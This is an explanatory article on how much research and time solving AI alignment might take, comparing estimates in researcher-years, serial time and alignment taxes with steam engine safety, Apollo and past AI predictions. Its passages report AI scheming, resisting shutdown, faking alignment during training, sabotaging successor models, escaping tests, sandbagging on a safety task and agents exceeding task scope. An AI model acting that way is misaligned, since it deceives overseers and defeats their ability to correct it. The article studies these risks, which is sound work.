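# How much research and time would solving AI alignment take?

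## What does an estimate of the work needed to solve alignment measure?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts 25 years of work on alignment, starting with a 2001 text by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some researchers think the remaining work is ordinary engineering, while others think it is a scientific problem that could take many decades.

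Alignment is a problem because developers build modern AI systems by repeating a simple optimisation step many times, using a great deal of computing power, rather than by writing their behaviour line by line, and only partly understand the resulting systems. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, distinguishes two things developers want from such a system: goal alignment, meaning that it tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, and value alignment, meaning that it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. He considers generalisation the basic difficulty, because smarter systems end up in situations less and less like those in their training. His example is the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside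 the scope of their task.

Some people think researchers must solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals has a reason to resist shutdown, hide what it can do and gather resources. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, where AIs acting against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. When a present-day model misbehaves, its developers notice and retrain it. *AGI ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers can't learn this way once a system is strong enough for its failure to kill everyone, so alignment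 has to work on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky also thinks there is a time limit, because he expects five more developers to reach the same dangerous capability within two years of the first.

Not everyone expects such a sharp break. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the path from current models to AI that does alignment research looks continuous, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. But concern about time is no longer limited to people who expect the break. Pachocki thought in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

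### Four quantities

An estimate of the work needed to solve alignment can measure any of four quantities. The first is total effort in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working full time on the problem for a year (some sources write "person-year"). The second is serial time, the calendar years that must pass because each step needs the result of the step before. The third is the size of the project, in money or staff. The fourth is calendar years until completion, which depend on the other three and on how many people actually work on the problem.

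Two problems can require the same amount of labor and money but very different amounts of time. Suppose each needs 600 researcher-years of work, which would cost $300 million at $500,000 per researcher-year. The first consists of 600 separate tests that each take one person a year, so a staff of 300 would finish in two years and a staff of ten in 60. The second is a chain of 15 steps, each of which occupies 20 people for two years and can't begin until the previous one is done. That is also 600 researcher-years (15 × 2 × 20), but it takes 30 years, and hiring another 280 people would not shorten it.

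Real research mixes serial and parallel work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a 2026 article about how fast technology can advance, describes engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to identify an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over. Adding engineers doesn't remove the time those rounds take, but an accurate enough simulator of the production line might, by letting them run the tests in parallel. So the amount of serial time depends on both the problem and the tools available. People disagree about how much of alignment is serial.

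Two real problems also have similar totals but involve very different kinds of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on a scale of possible difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" to "impossible". The essay estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years, spread over about 200 years. Its estimate for P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, is 6,000 to 60,000. These are Fermi estimates, rough figures built by multiplying guesses, and many of the guesses came from a language model. The P versus NP total also depends on a figure for the share of the work already done, which the essay calls very arbitrary. But the two kinds of work would differ even if the totals were far off. Most of the steam engine total comes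 from boiler inspectors, who numbered in the hundreds at a time. Very few people are able and willing to work on P versus NP, and more funding would not quickly increase their number.

Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, a page from an online reference work, draws a similar distinction for alignment. A problem may be easy but still need somebody to solve it. It may yield to extra effort, which gives careless competitors a head start. Or it may be conceptual and take a long time because the work must be done in sequence, in which case the page recommends starting sooner. Someone who thinks alignment is the second kind of problem will naturally estimate the work in money and staff, while someone who thinks it is the third will estimate it in decades. Their estimates can therefore seem to conflict over the amount of work when the disagreement is about the kind of problem.

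### What counts as solved

Every estimate also needs an end point, and people who write about alignment use very different ones.

The most demanding standard is a theory, or a set of methods, that holds for any superintelligence, however powerful. Carlsmith calls this "safety at all scales" and thinks human researchers should not aim for it. By his definition, people have solved alignment once they have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main useful work out of them, and have not lost control. The agents need only be barely superintelligent, since they could then help with the stronger systems that follow. He argues that if these agents tried their hardest and found no safe way to go further, humans would not have found one either. He also allows that people could come to no harm without ever solving the problem. They might avoid it by not building superintelligent agents,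 or handle it by building them and using them only for limited tasks such as mathematics research. An estimate of the work needed to "solve" alignment does not measure the work needed for either of these.

Yudkowsky's bar looks much lower. He would accept one powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities or more) that carries out a single task large enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proof or a perfect match with human values. Yudkowsky thinks this lower bar removes very little of the work, because practically all of the difficulty is in making everyone's death less than certain. From there, he writes, getting the risk below 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

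His essay also gives two estimates that sound more hopeful. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. With unlimited retries, he thinks they would work out those ideas themselves in a hundred years. He compares the missing ideas to ReLU, a one-line function that neural network researchers took decades to adopt in place of a more fragile one. If he is right, nearly all of the work is finding the right ideas, and that is much harder to estimate than the time needed to build the system.

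Leike would stop earlier than either. He argues that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it; they don't need to align superintelligence themselves. In his view, human experts could still read and check such a model's work, and if humans could eventually have found out how to align superintelligence, the model could too. An estimate with this end point counts human effort only up to the handover. Adding the AI labour that follows would give a far larger total for the same plan.

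How much this saves depends on what the handover requires. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* requires that the AIs not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who oversee them, and that they do good work on open-ended, conceptually confusing questions where people cannot effectively check the answers. With a good start on both, it puts the AIs' chance of managing the remaining risks above 90%, with only a modest lead time over other dangers, such as a month. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from May 2026, focuses on the evidence. Someone has to estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming, and the estimate has to be both accurate and reassuring. If that generation will itself do alignment research, the estimate must also cover whether anyone will be able to assess its results. An estimate of the work needed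 to solve alignment leaves all of this out if it stops when the model is good enough.

Leike's case relies on people being able to read what the models do, and he says alignment today is "on easy mode" for that reason. Evan Hubinger made the same observation in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and concluded that researchers had not yet really faced the hard part. People may already be losing this ability to read what models do. Pachocki reported ten months later that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning, the method it was mainly counting on to check whether alignment training had worked.

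Alignment work may have no end point. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that each more sophisticated model may need stronger methods than the last, so the task is to keep the methods ahead of the models. The work would then be better measured in researcher-years per generation of AI, and a total would mean little until the generations stop. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* goes further and likens hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper titled "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". This objection is strong against the first end point but weaker against Yudkowsky's and Leike's, because the completion of a system that performs one decisive task, or a justified handover to AI researchers, either happens by a certain date or does not.

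### The alignment tax, and the time available

One way to avoid choosing a unit is to ask how much longer it takes to build AI if it must be safe. Researchers call the extra burden of alignment the "alignment tax" and measure it in several ways. Leike's earlier post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists lost performance, extra development effort and delay before release. He roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, which later fell to about three as the team reused its code and data.

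Those are taxes on a single product. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, defines a tax on the whole undertaking, as a ratio of years:

alignment tax = (years to build AGI if humanity waits until it is more than 95% confident that the AGI is safe) ÷ (years to build AGI in the world as it is)

The post then assigns ratios to three groups. Machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem get a ratio of about 1, and leading labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind get about 1.1 to 1.5. According to the post, many researchers at places like MIRI give substantial weight to a ratio of 2 or more, with some chance of a much higher figure. These ratios are the post's interpretation of each group's attitude, and the groups did not supply them. If AGI were otherwise ten years away, the labs' range would mean a delay of one to five years, and a ratio of 2 would mean a delay of ten.

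The ratio depends on how far off AGI is as well as on how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research, which can be done alongside other AI work. The tax is 1 if AGI is 20 years off, because the research finishes first, but 5 if AGI is two years off. Two people who agree about the difficulty of alignment can therefore report very different taxes because they expect AGI at different times.

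The estimate also depends on how confident a project must be of success. In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version of the comparison in *Aligning adds time*. He claimed that a careful project would take at least 50% more serial time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project took two years, the ratio would be at least 1.5, and if it took ten years, at least 1.2, which seems close to the view the forum post ascribes to the labs. But Yudkowsky's careful project only had to keep its chance of success above 25%, and waiting for 95% confidence could take far longer.

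Whatever their unit, these estimates matter because they help in judging whether the remaining work can be finished in the time available. Suppose R researcher-years of work remain, the field completes r of them each calendar year, and the longest chain of dependent steps takes S years. The research will then take at least R/r or S years, whichever is larger. The time available is T, the number of years until AI is capable enough that a failure could be beyond repair. Estimating T requires an AI timeline, which is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Hiring and AI assistance can raise r, better tools can shorten S, and a slowdown in AI development would lengthen T.

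*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the field is 10% to 20% done and concludes that it will very likely not finish in time. Turning such a percentage into a date requires knowing how fast effort is growing and how much of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. If a field's yearly effort has always doubled every three years, its cumulative effort doubles every three years too. If that growth continues, a field that is one-eighth done in researcher-years will finish in nine years, however long the first eighth took. But it will need at least 30 years if the remaining work includes a sequence of steps that takes that long.

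## How much work do people in the field think is needed?

Few people have published a figure for the total work that alignment needs. People in the field more often compare alignment to another hard problem, and many use the scale in a diagram that Chris Olah posted on Twitter in 2023. Its horizontal axis has five labels, from easiest to hardest: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Curves on the diagram show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a secondary peak around impossible.

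### What Olah's scale measures

"As hard as the steam engine" could mean that alignment will take as much total effort as the steam engine did, or that it is the same kind of problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (Dickens, 2026) questioned how reassuring that label is, and its readers disagreed about what the label means. One treated the scale as mainly quantitative and thought its axis could be replaced with person-hours. Another thought Olah meant that today's training and testing methods, or others no harder to find, would keep working all the way to superintelligence. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also sorts by kind of problem. It matches Olah's easy cases with situations where the main dangers are reckless developers, misuse and institutional mistakes, and it puts increasingly hard technical problems in the middle of its range.

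Effort alone doesn't easily explain the order of the labels. Olah places P versus NP above Apollo, but *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the total effort for P versus NP at roughly a hundredth of Apollo's, close to its figure for steam engine safety. Roger Dearnaley, who wrote the essay, concludes that past Apollo the scale measures how much a problem depends on a change of paradigm. He thinks clear evidence that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding, while clear evidence that it is a problem like P versus NP would make an enforced pause in AI development the only rational course.

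### An estimate in researcher-years

To put numbers on the labels, Dearnaley asked Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, for Fermi estimates of past work. He then used several models to estimate how much work has been done on alignment so far.

| Problem | What the estimate includes | Period | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Safety work only, with boiler inspection | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
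| Rocketry through Apollo | All rocketry that led to the US Moon landings | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP | Work so far | 55 years since Stephen Cook framed it | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Alignment | Work so far | 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The steam engine figure covers only people whose main job was safety. It consists of 100 to 300 researcher-years by early inventors, 500 to 1,200 on thermodynamics, 2,000 to 8,000 on materials testing, valves and safety codes, and 10,000 to 20,000 of boiler inspection. These add up to 12,600 to 29,500, so the stated lower total of 15,000 is a little too high. The inspection figure is also uncertain. The accompanying note gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 researcher-years if there were that many throughout.

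About 97% of the rocketry figure falls between 1958 and 1972. The figure includes far more than safety work, because Dearnaley found it hard to separate safety from the rest of the engineering needed to reach the Moon. The gap of more than a hundredfold between the two labels therefore partly reflects what each total includes.

For alignment, Dearnaley started from Stephen McAleese's 2025 count of full-time safety researchers, but wanted the total to include a share of the time of anyone who spends more than a quarter of their work on safety. The language models' estimates ranged from 3,500 to 7,900 researcher-years at the low end to 12,000 to 26,000 at the high end. OpenAI's models tended to give higher figures than Anthropic's once they did their own research. He found no clear reason for the difference, and considered whether one of them was deliberately doing badly because the task concerned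 AI safety. He then added 100 to 1,200 researcher-years for theoretical work on how language models learn, much as he had counted thermodynamics for the steam engine. Combining the lowest minimum with the highest maximum gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000.

The low end of that range is doubtful. Opus had estimated 5,000 to 7,500 researcher-years under McAleese's strict definition, and a wider definition should not produce a smaller total.

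Dearnaley next looked at how far the older fields had progressed after the same amount of work. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 researcher-years around 1870. By then engineers had the safety valve and the first two laws of thermodynamics, but still had 75% to 88% of the detailed work to do. The field reached 10,000 researcher-years in the 1880s and 27,000 around 1900, when it was almost finished or already finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 around 1945, when German V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles. It reached 27,000 around 1954, when the American Redstone missile had flown 200 miles before crashing, and most informed observers would have said a crewed Moon landing was decades or generations away. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced today than steam engine safety was after equal effort, but more advanced than rocketry was, so he concludes that it will probably take more work than steam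 engine safety and less than Apollo.

The comparison with steam engines is fairly sound, and leaving out the inspectors strengthens it. The rest of the work on steam safety took 2,600 to 9,500 researcher-years. Alignment has probably taken about that much already, and few people in the field would say it is nearly done. The comparison with rocketry is weaker. Dearnaley's main evidence is that stock market investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AGI, whereas nobody made a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. But investors can be confident about AGI without knowing much about alignment.

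### How much of the work is done

Dearnaley guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. His estimate is about 10% if he counts all the work, and perhaps 20% if he leaves out time-consuming detailed work like boiler inspection, which he thinks reliable AI might take over in a few years. He calls both figures a gut feeling, but he is more certain that the field is not 40% done.

His optimism comes mostly from progress over the past five years. Researchers used to worry that someone would have to write human values down as a formula to train an AI on, which would be hopeless because those values are so complicated. Language models pick up a good understanding of human values from text, so he considers this worry resolved. He adds that this understanding does not remove the danger of extinction, which comes from an AI that doesn't care what people want. He also counts "model organisms" as progress.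 Researchers deliberately train these models to misbehave so that they can practise detecting and correcting the misbehaviour.

Dearnaley does not turn his percentages into a total, but anyone can derive one from his figures:

3,600 ÷ 0.20 = 18,000 researcher-years

27,000 ÷ 0.10 = 270,000 researcher-years

The middle figure of 10,000 implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. The bottom of the range is too low for the whole job because the 20% figure leaves out the detailed work. Using 10% at both ends gives 36,000 to 270,000, which is more than the figure for steam engine safety and less than a tenth of the figure for rocketry.

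The weakest part of this calculation is the percentage of the work already done. If alignment needed 3.5 million researcher-years, as rocketry did through Apollo, the work so far would be between 0.1% and 0.8% of the total. Whether alignment needs tens of thousands of researcher-years or millions depends on whether the field is 10% done or less than 1% done, and nobody knows how to measure that. An engineer who guessed from the Redstone in 1954 that rocketry was 10% of the way to the Moon would have underestimated the total work by a factor of about 13.

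Dividing by the percentage also assumes that each further step takes as much work as the earlier ones. Dearnaley expects a very large amount of painstaking work near the end, when researchers basically know what to do but are still reducing the chance of failure. If his 10% describes how much people understand, and what remains is mostly labour, the total could be well above 270,000.

A researcher-year may also produce more today than it did in 1880, because tools are better, results spread faster and researchers can repeat many alignment experiments cheaply. Dearnaley accepts this but thinks his guess already allows for it, since he based it on recent progress that had the same advantages. That reasoning works for his percentage, but not for the comparison with older fields at equal effort. If a modern researcher-year produces as much as three from the steam age, alignment has already had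 the equivalent of 10,800 to 81,000 steam-age researcher-years, and its unfinished state compares less favorably with the older fields.

The total number of researcher-years would matter much less if alignment turned out to resemble the P versus NP problem. Dearnaley thinks anyone who believes it does has to accept that much of today's work will not help with superintelligence, and that success depends on some abstract advance that very few people are working on or that nobody has thought of. He doubts both claims. Most safety work in other fields adds layers of precautions and patches holes, and he expects alignment to look more like air safety than like cryptography.

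He also questions the assumption that people would need motivational methods too clever for a superintelligence to understand. He writes that evolution motivates him with simple chemicals such as oxytocin, and that he understands how they work and is content to go along with them. This is only partly reassuring, because he also describes himself as strongly attached to the rewards evolution gave him but only weakly aligned with reproductive success, which those rewards evolved to promote. A superintelligence that related to its developers' intentions in the same way could be content and still misaligned. Dearnaley agrees that his method would have to do better than evolution, and that his own experience is dangerously far from a test on a superintelligence.

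### Whether today's models are evidence

In November 2025 Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued that current language models are pretty well aligned, but that their good behaviour is little evidence of how difficult the remaining work is. If the only task left is to train away bad behaviour that developers can easily detect, he puts alignment at the trivial or steam engine level and expects them to manage it. He thinks it could still be at the Apollo level, because researchers have little evidence against that. He is somewhat sceptical that it is at the P versus NP level, though he thinks the difficulty could come close.

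One reason is that people could still read what models did and correct their mistakes. They lose this ability once a model's actions are too complex to follow and its mistakes too subtle to notice. Hubinger wrote that help from another model was sometimes useful, but only because the records people had to read were so long.

The other reason concerns why a model behaves well, since a model that behaves well only because it expects a test may behave differently when nobody can check. At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways this could go badly wrong and given each a probability of causing a catastrophe:

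- Learning to predict text might by itself produce a misaligned agent. He gave this 5% to 10% and has since lowered it to 1% to 5%, because much larger models have remained predictors.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from text. He gave this 10% to 15%. Developers have since seen it happen, but in models that wrote out their bad reasoning openly and were easy to catch.
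- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. He gave this 20% to 25%.

The last of these worries Hubinger most. Training on such tasks directly rewards a model for seeking resources and influence. An agent with its own long-term goals also has a reason to act aligned during training, so that it can keep those goals until release. Once it does, training that scores only results does not constrain its goals, and they can drift in any direction. In November 2025 he thought developers had not yet done enough training on such tasks to find out whether he was right, though they were clearly moving towards it.

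Hubinger's argument is persuasive because we would expect the same observations so far at either level of difficulty. Developers should find it easy to correct models they can check if alignment is as hard as the steam engine, and also if it is as hard as Apollo because of models that nobody can check. The good behaviour of current models therefore does little to distinguish the two, and it is some of the same evidence that Dearnaley used to reach 10%. But the argument shows only that alignment could be as hard as Apollo, not that it is. Hubinger doesn't estimate researcher-years, so "Apollo" in his essay is a rough level of difficulty.

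### Could an easy problem still be fatal?

Dickens disputed Hubinger's claim that developers can solve alignment if it is only as hard as the steam engine. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, but it had various problems and he eventually gave up on improving it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot completed the first steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. He left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall.

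Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765. They know about steam pumps but have never heard of brakes or steering, and if they get anything wrong they die.

In one scenario Dickens describes, a developer aligns a model that is not quite powerful enough to kill everyone and then scales it up. The same methods fail on the stronger model. A little tinkering would fix them, but the model is clever enough to pass the tests and escape first. In another, a developer knows how to align superintelligence but skips the work for fear of a competitor. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. According to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, some of MIRI's leaders have occasionally said that alignment might be fairly easy and that people would still have a very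 good chance of getting it wrong.

One reader replied that a fair interpretation of Olah's scale already includes the difficulty of succeeding on the first attempt. On that reading, if alignment must be solved on the first attempt, it is harder than the steam engine problem Dickens calls it. Another reader asked how the essay justifies treating a fatal problem as likely rather than just possible. A new problem might appear at any step of a continuous process, but that doesn't make a fatal one likely at every step.

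The objection about the label seems right, but accepting it makes effort a poor guide to where alignment belongs on the scale. Early steam engines often exploded and killed people, and engineers learned from the explosions. Steam safety took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years with two centuries of accidents to study, and nobody knows how many it would have taken without them. More research would not solve the separate problem of a careless developer who decides not to use it.

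### Estimates in years

Unusually, the alignment researcher John Wentworth has published a figure in years for his own programme. In *The Plan*, from the end of 2021, he proposed to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to identify what a physical system is trying to achieve, and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this better than a 50% chance of working in time. The post's figure of "10-15 years" is his AI timeline at that date, not an estimate of how long the work would take.

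A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he disclosed that he had privately expected the work to take about eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for getting from theory to practice, though he expected the two to overlap. He extrapolated this from his gut feeling about the rate of progress. Unlike his 50% figure, the estimate didn't allow for the tendency of plans to overrun.

Eight years from the end of 2021 would be the end of 2029. Wentworth had also expected that within about five years, or around the end of 2026, alignment researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. By the December 2023 version of *The Plan*, the goal had become to find a reliable way to read an AI's internal concepts, choose a good target among them and point the AI's search at it.

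In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth gives no number of years. He calls natural latents a major foothold. They are a mathematical account of which information about a system is worth keeping in a summary of it. He describes the search for the next foothold as "wide open" and very exploratory. He had expected the concepts to take about three of the eight years, but after four he was still looking for the next foothold, so the work seems to be behind schedule. A reader who had followed the research closely until mid-2024 also thought it was less far along than Wentworth believed.

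The eight years apply only to one small group's approach and can't be converted into a total for the field. Wentworth thinks much other work can't substitute for his, because without a better understanding researchers can't tell whether an experiment has brought them closer to a solution. As he puts it, no reasonable amount of work on extending the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon. But he doesn't treat eight years as a minimum. If AGI were 18 to 24 months away, he would stop his research and build the best system he could with what he understood by then.

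Other researchers take the time a plan could provide and estimate how much risk would remain. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out how much time for safety work each level of political will could allow: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years with action by the US government, and two to nine months if a leading AI company acts alone and uses its lead. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

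Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and his colleagues also allow a decade. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the interview, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. Some of that risk may come from dangers other than misalignment.

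Neither decade is an estimate of when researchers would finish. A decade may be enough for someone who would accept a risk of 7% or 15%, but too short for someone who wants 1%. Wentworth's figure of eight years has a definite end point, but it doesn't include an estimate of the risk that would remain when he reached it.

### Time without retries

Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred years assumes unlimited retries. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think that if humanity instead had three hundred years to develop a theory of intelligence but could never see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, it would very likely settle on a wrong answer. They write this in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

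Both figures are round numbers with no calculation behind them. The important claim is that three times as many years would not make up for losing the chance to retry.

A simple example shows how that could be true. Suppose researchers have ten theories of how to align a superintelligence. Only one is right, but all ten fit everything they know about weaker systems. Their first attempt has a 10% chance of success. If they can retry, each failure rules out a theory, so they succeed by the tenth attempt at the latest. If they get only one attempt, their chance stays at 10% even after another two hundred years of thought, unless that work reveals a way to tell the theories apart in advance.

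Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with the history of astronomy. Scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes around the Earth, until Galileo built a telescope and saw moons circling Jupiter. The two argue that in alignment, the evidence that overturned a false consensus would be an unfriendly superintelligence, and nobody would survive to improve the theory.

The example supports a weaker claim. Galileo overturned the consensus with a better instrument, and he didn't have to survive a failed attempt first. A new instrument could do the same for alignment if it let researchers tell the ten theories apart using systems too weak to be dangerous. Hubinger hopes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can do this. He argues that a more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned in a test, but it doesn't clearly get better at not thinking about the fact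 that it is pretending.

Many researchers, including Leike, expect evidence from weaker AI systems to apply to stronger ones. A reader of Dickens's essay argued that if current approaches work, superintelligence will be a larger version of existing systems, and developers will have trained many smaller versions first. Dearnaley adds that an AI with less than human intelligence can attempt lies, blackmail and sabotage. It needs to be smarter than people only to succeed, so researchers can safely study the attempts in models that fail.

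Some people who replied to Hubinger turn this into an argument by induction. They say current models are well aligned and fairly capable, so they can help people supervise a slightly more capable successor, which can then help with the next. If every step is small enough, nobody has to align a system far more capable than any they have tested.

*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* warns that some people assume experiments will be enough to solve alignment because they think it is too hard to solve in one attempt and so must be solved by experiment. This reasoning is flawed because researchers could need more attempts and not get them.

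Hubinger calls the induction the main hope and gives it a reasonable chance. He has doubts partly because he thinks the gap in ability between one model and the next is growing. Others answer that this depends on how ability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from benchmark scores has risen in a straight line.

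He worries more about sabotage. A misaligned model that is too weak to take over the world can still break the chain if it helps to design its successor. It can align the successor with itself and leave the takeover to a later, more capable model. People would then have to notice the failure while the model responsible was still weak enough to correct.

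## How well have earlier estimates of this kind turned out?

Nobody has finished aligning a superintelligence, so estimates of the work can't be checked against the real total. The closest evidence comes from predictions of how long it would take to build intelligent machines, and from alignment groups' plans for their own research. Most of the famous predictions and plans were too optimistic. But some of the people who made them promised less than is now remembered, and some never got the staff or money they had assumed.

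### Dartmouth and the predictions that followed

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men for two months, or about 1.7 researcher-years. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves, though people often describe the proposal as a plan to solve the whole problem in one summer. According to AIWS, an AI policy initiative, they estimated the cost at $13,500. The Rockefeller Foundation eventually paid $7,500.

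The workshop took place in the summer of 1956, and participants came and went. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had done most of the work before they came. The proposers never said what would count as a significant advance, so it is hard to say whether the summer produced one.

More specifically, McCarthy and colleagues misjudged which resource was scarce. They allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them. Computers that use language well arrived more than 60 years later and needed vastly more computing power than existed in 1955. Inviting more scientists would not have made up for that shortage.

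Later predictions were bolder. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Two years later Minsky wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both deadlines passed with the work far from done, although Simon and Minsky knew the field as well as anyone. Neither man gave a figure for staff or money, so we can't tell whether they underestimated the work or overestimated how many people would be doing it.

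### A small team to build Friendly AI

Yudkowsky originally planned to build a superhuman AI. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute, not yet founded, would announce on 6 July 2007 that it was testing an AI.

A much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), followed on 1 January 2000. It proposed creating a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for finishing before someone developed nanotechnology weapons that could wipe out humanity, not the dates he considered most likely.

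He also estimated the resources:

- About $100,000 would be enough to start, though he wanted $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years.
- The institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He thought a group of that size could probably finish if it had unlimited time, but perhaps not by 2010.
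- With funding of $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely be able to make it", and might even beat the deadline.

Yudkowsky warned that even the order of magnitude of the financial figures was a guess. He also quoted John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects would be enough, together with one person as capable as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and he aspired to be that person himself.

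Over the next year his estimates became more optimistic. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 and added a note to the plan saying that a private team might manage with fewer resources than he had thought. In January, Yudkowsky (2001) said in a mailing-list message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. When another member of the list asked to see the project plan, he replied that he had not yet written down a design, raised the money or hired any engineers. By July, Yudkowsky (2001) was more cautious, predicting in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that "the problem will expand as we try to solve it".

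His estimate for alignment itself dates from June of that year. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected even a rushed project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on making the AI friendly as on everything else. That is an alignment tax of at most 1.1, measured in programming effort. By 2017 he was claiming that alignment would add at least 50% or two years, whichever was less, to a project's serial time. His view of the burden had clearly changed, although the two figures are in different units and even in 2001 he thought that working out how to make an AI friendly might take deeper understanding than creating an AI.

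The institute never got far enough to test either the dates or the factor of ten. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute began developing a programming language for the project in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still writing about the need for "extremely bright programmers". In 2010, the target year, the institute changed its official mission from developing a safe AI to developing the theory of one.

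The institute also never had the billion dollars that Yudkowsky thought would make success definite. According to Timelines, the institute's fundraisers in 2006 and 2010 offered to match donations up to $100,000 and $125,000. In his plan, a budget of that size would support one or two projects. The dates were plainly too early for the institute as it existed, but nobody tested what it could have done with a billion dollars.

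### MIRI's research agenda

The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and turned to mathematical research. In a conversation that October (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky described its strategy as gathering people who could map out all the theoretical problems "between here and there" and finding the money to pay them. He thought safety had to be part of an AI's design from the beginning. If someone built a system that modified itself by trial and error, he said, it might take "an additional 50 years of research" to get useful output from it, and the idea still scared him.

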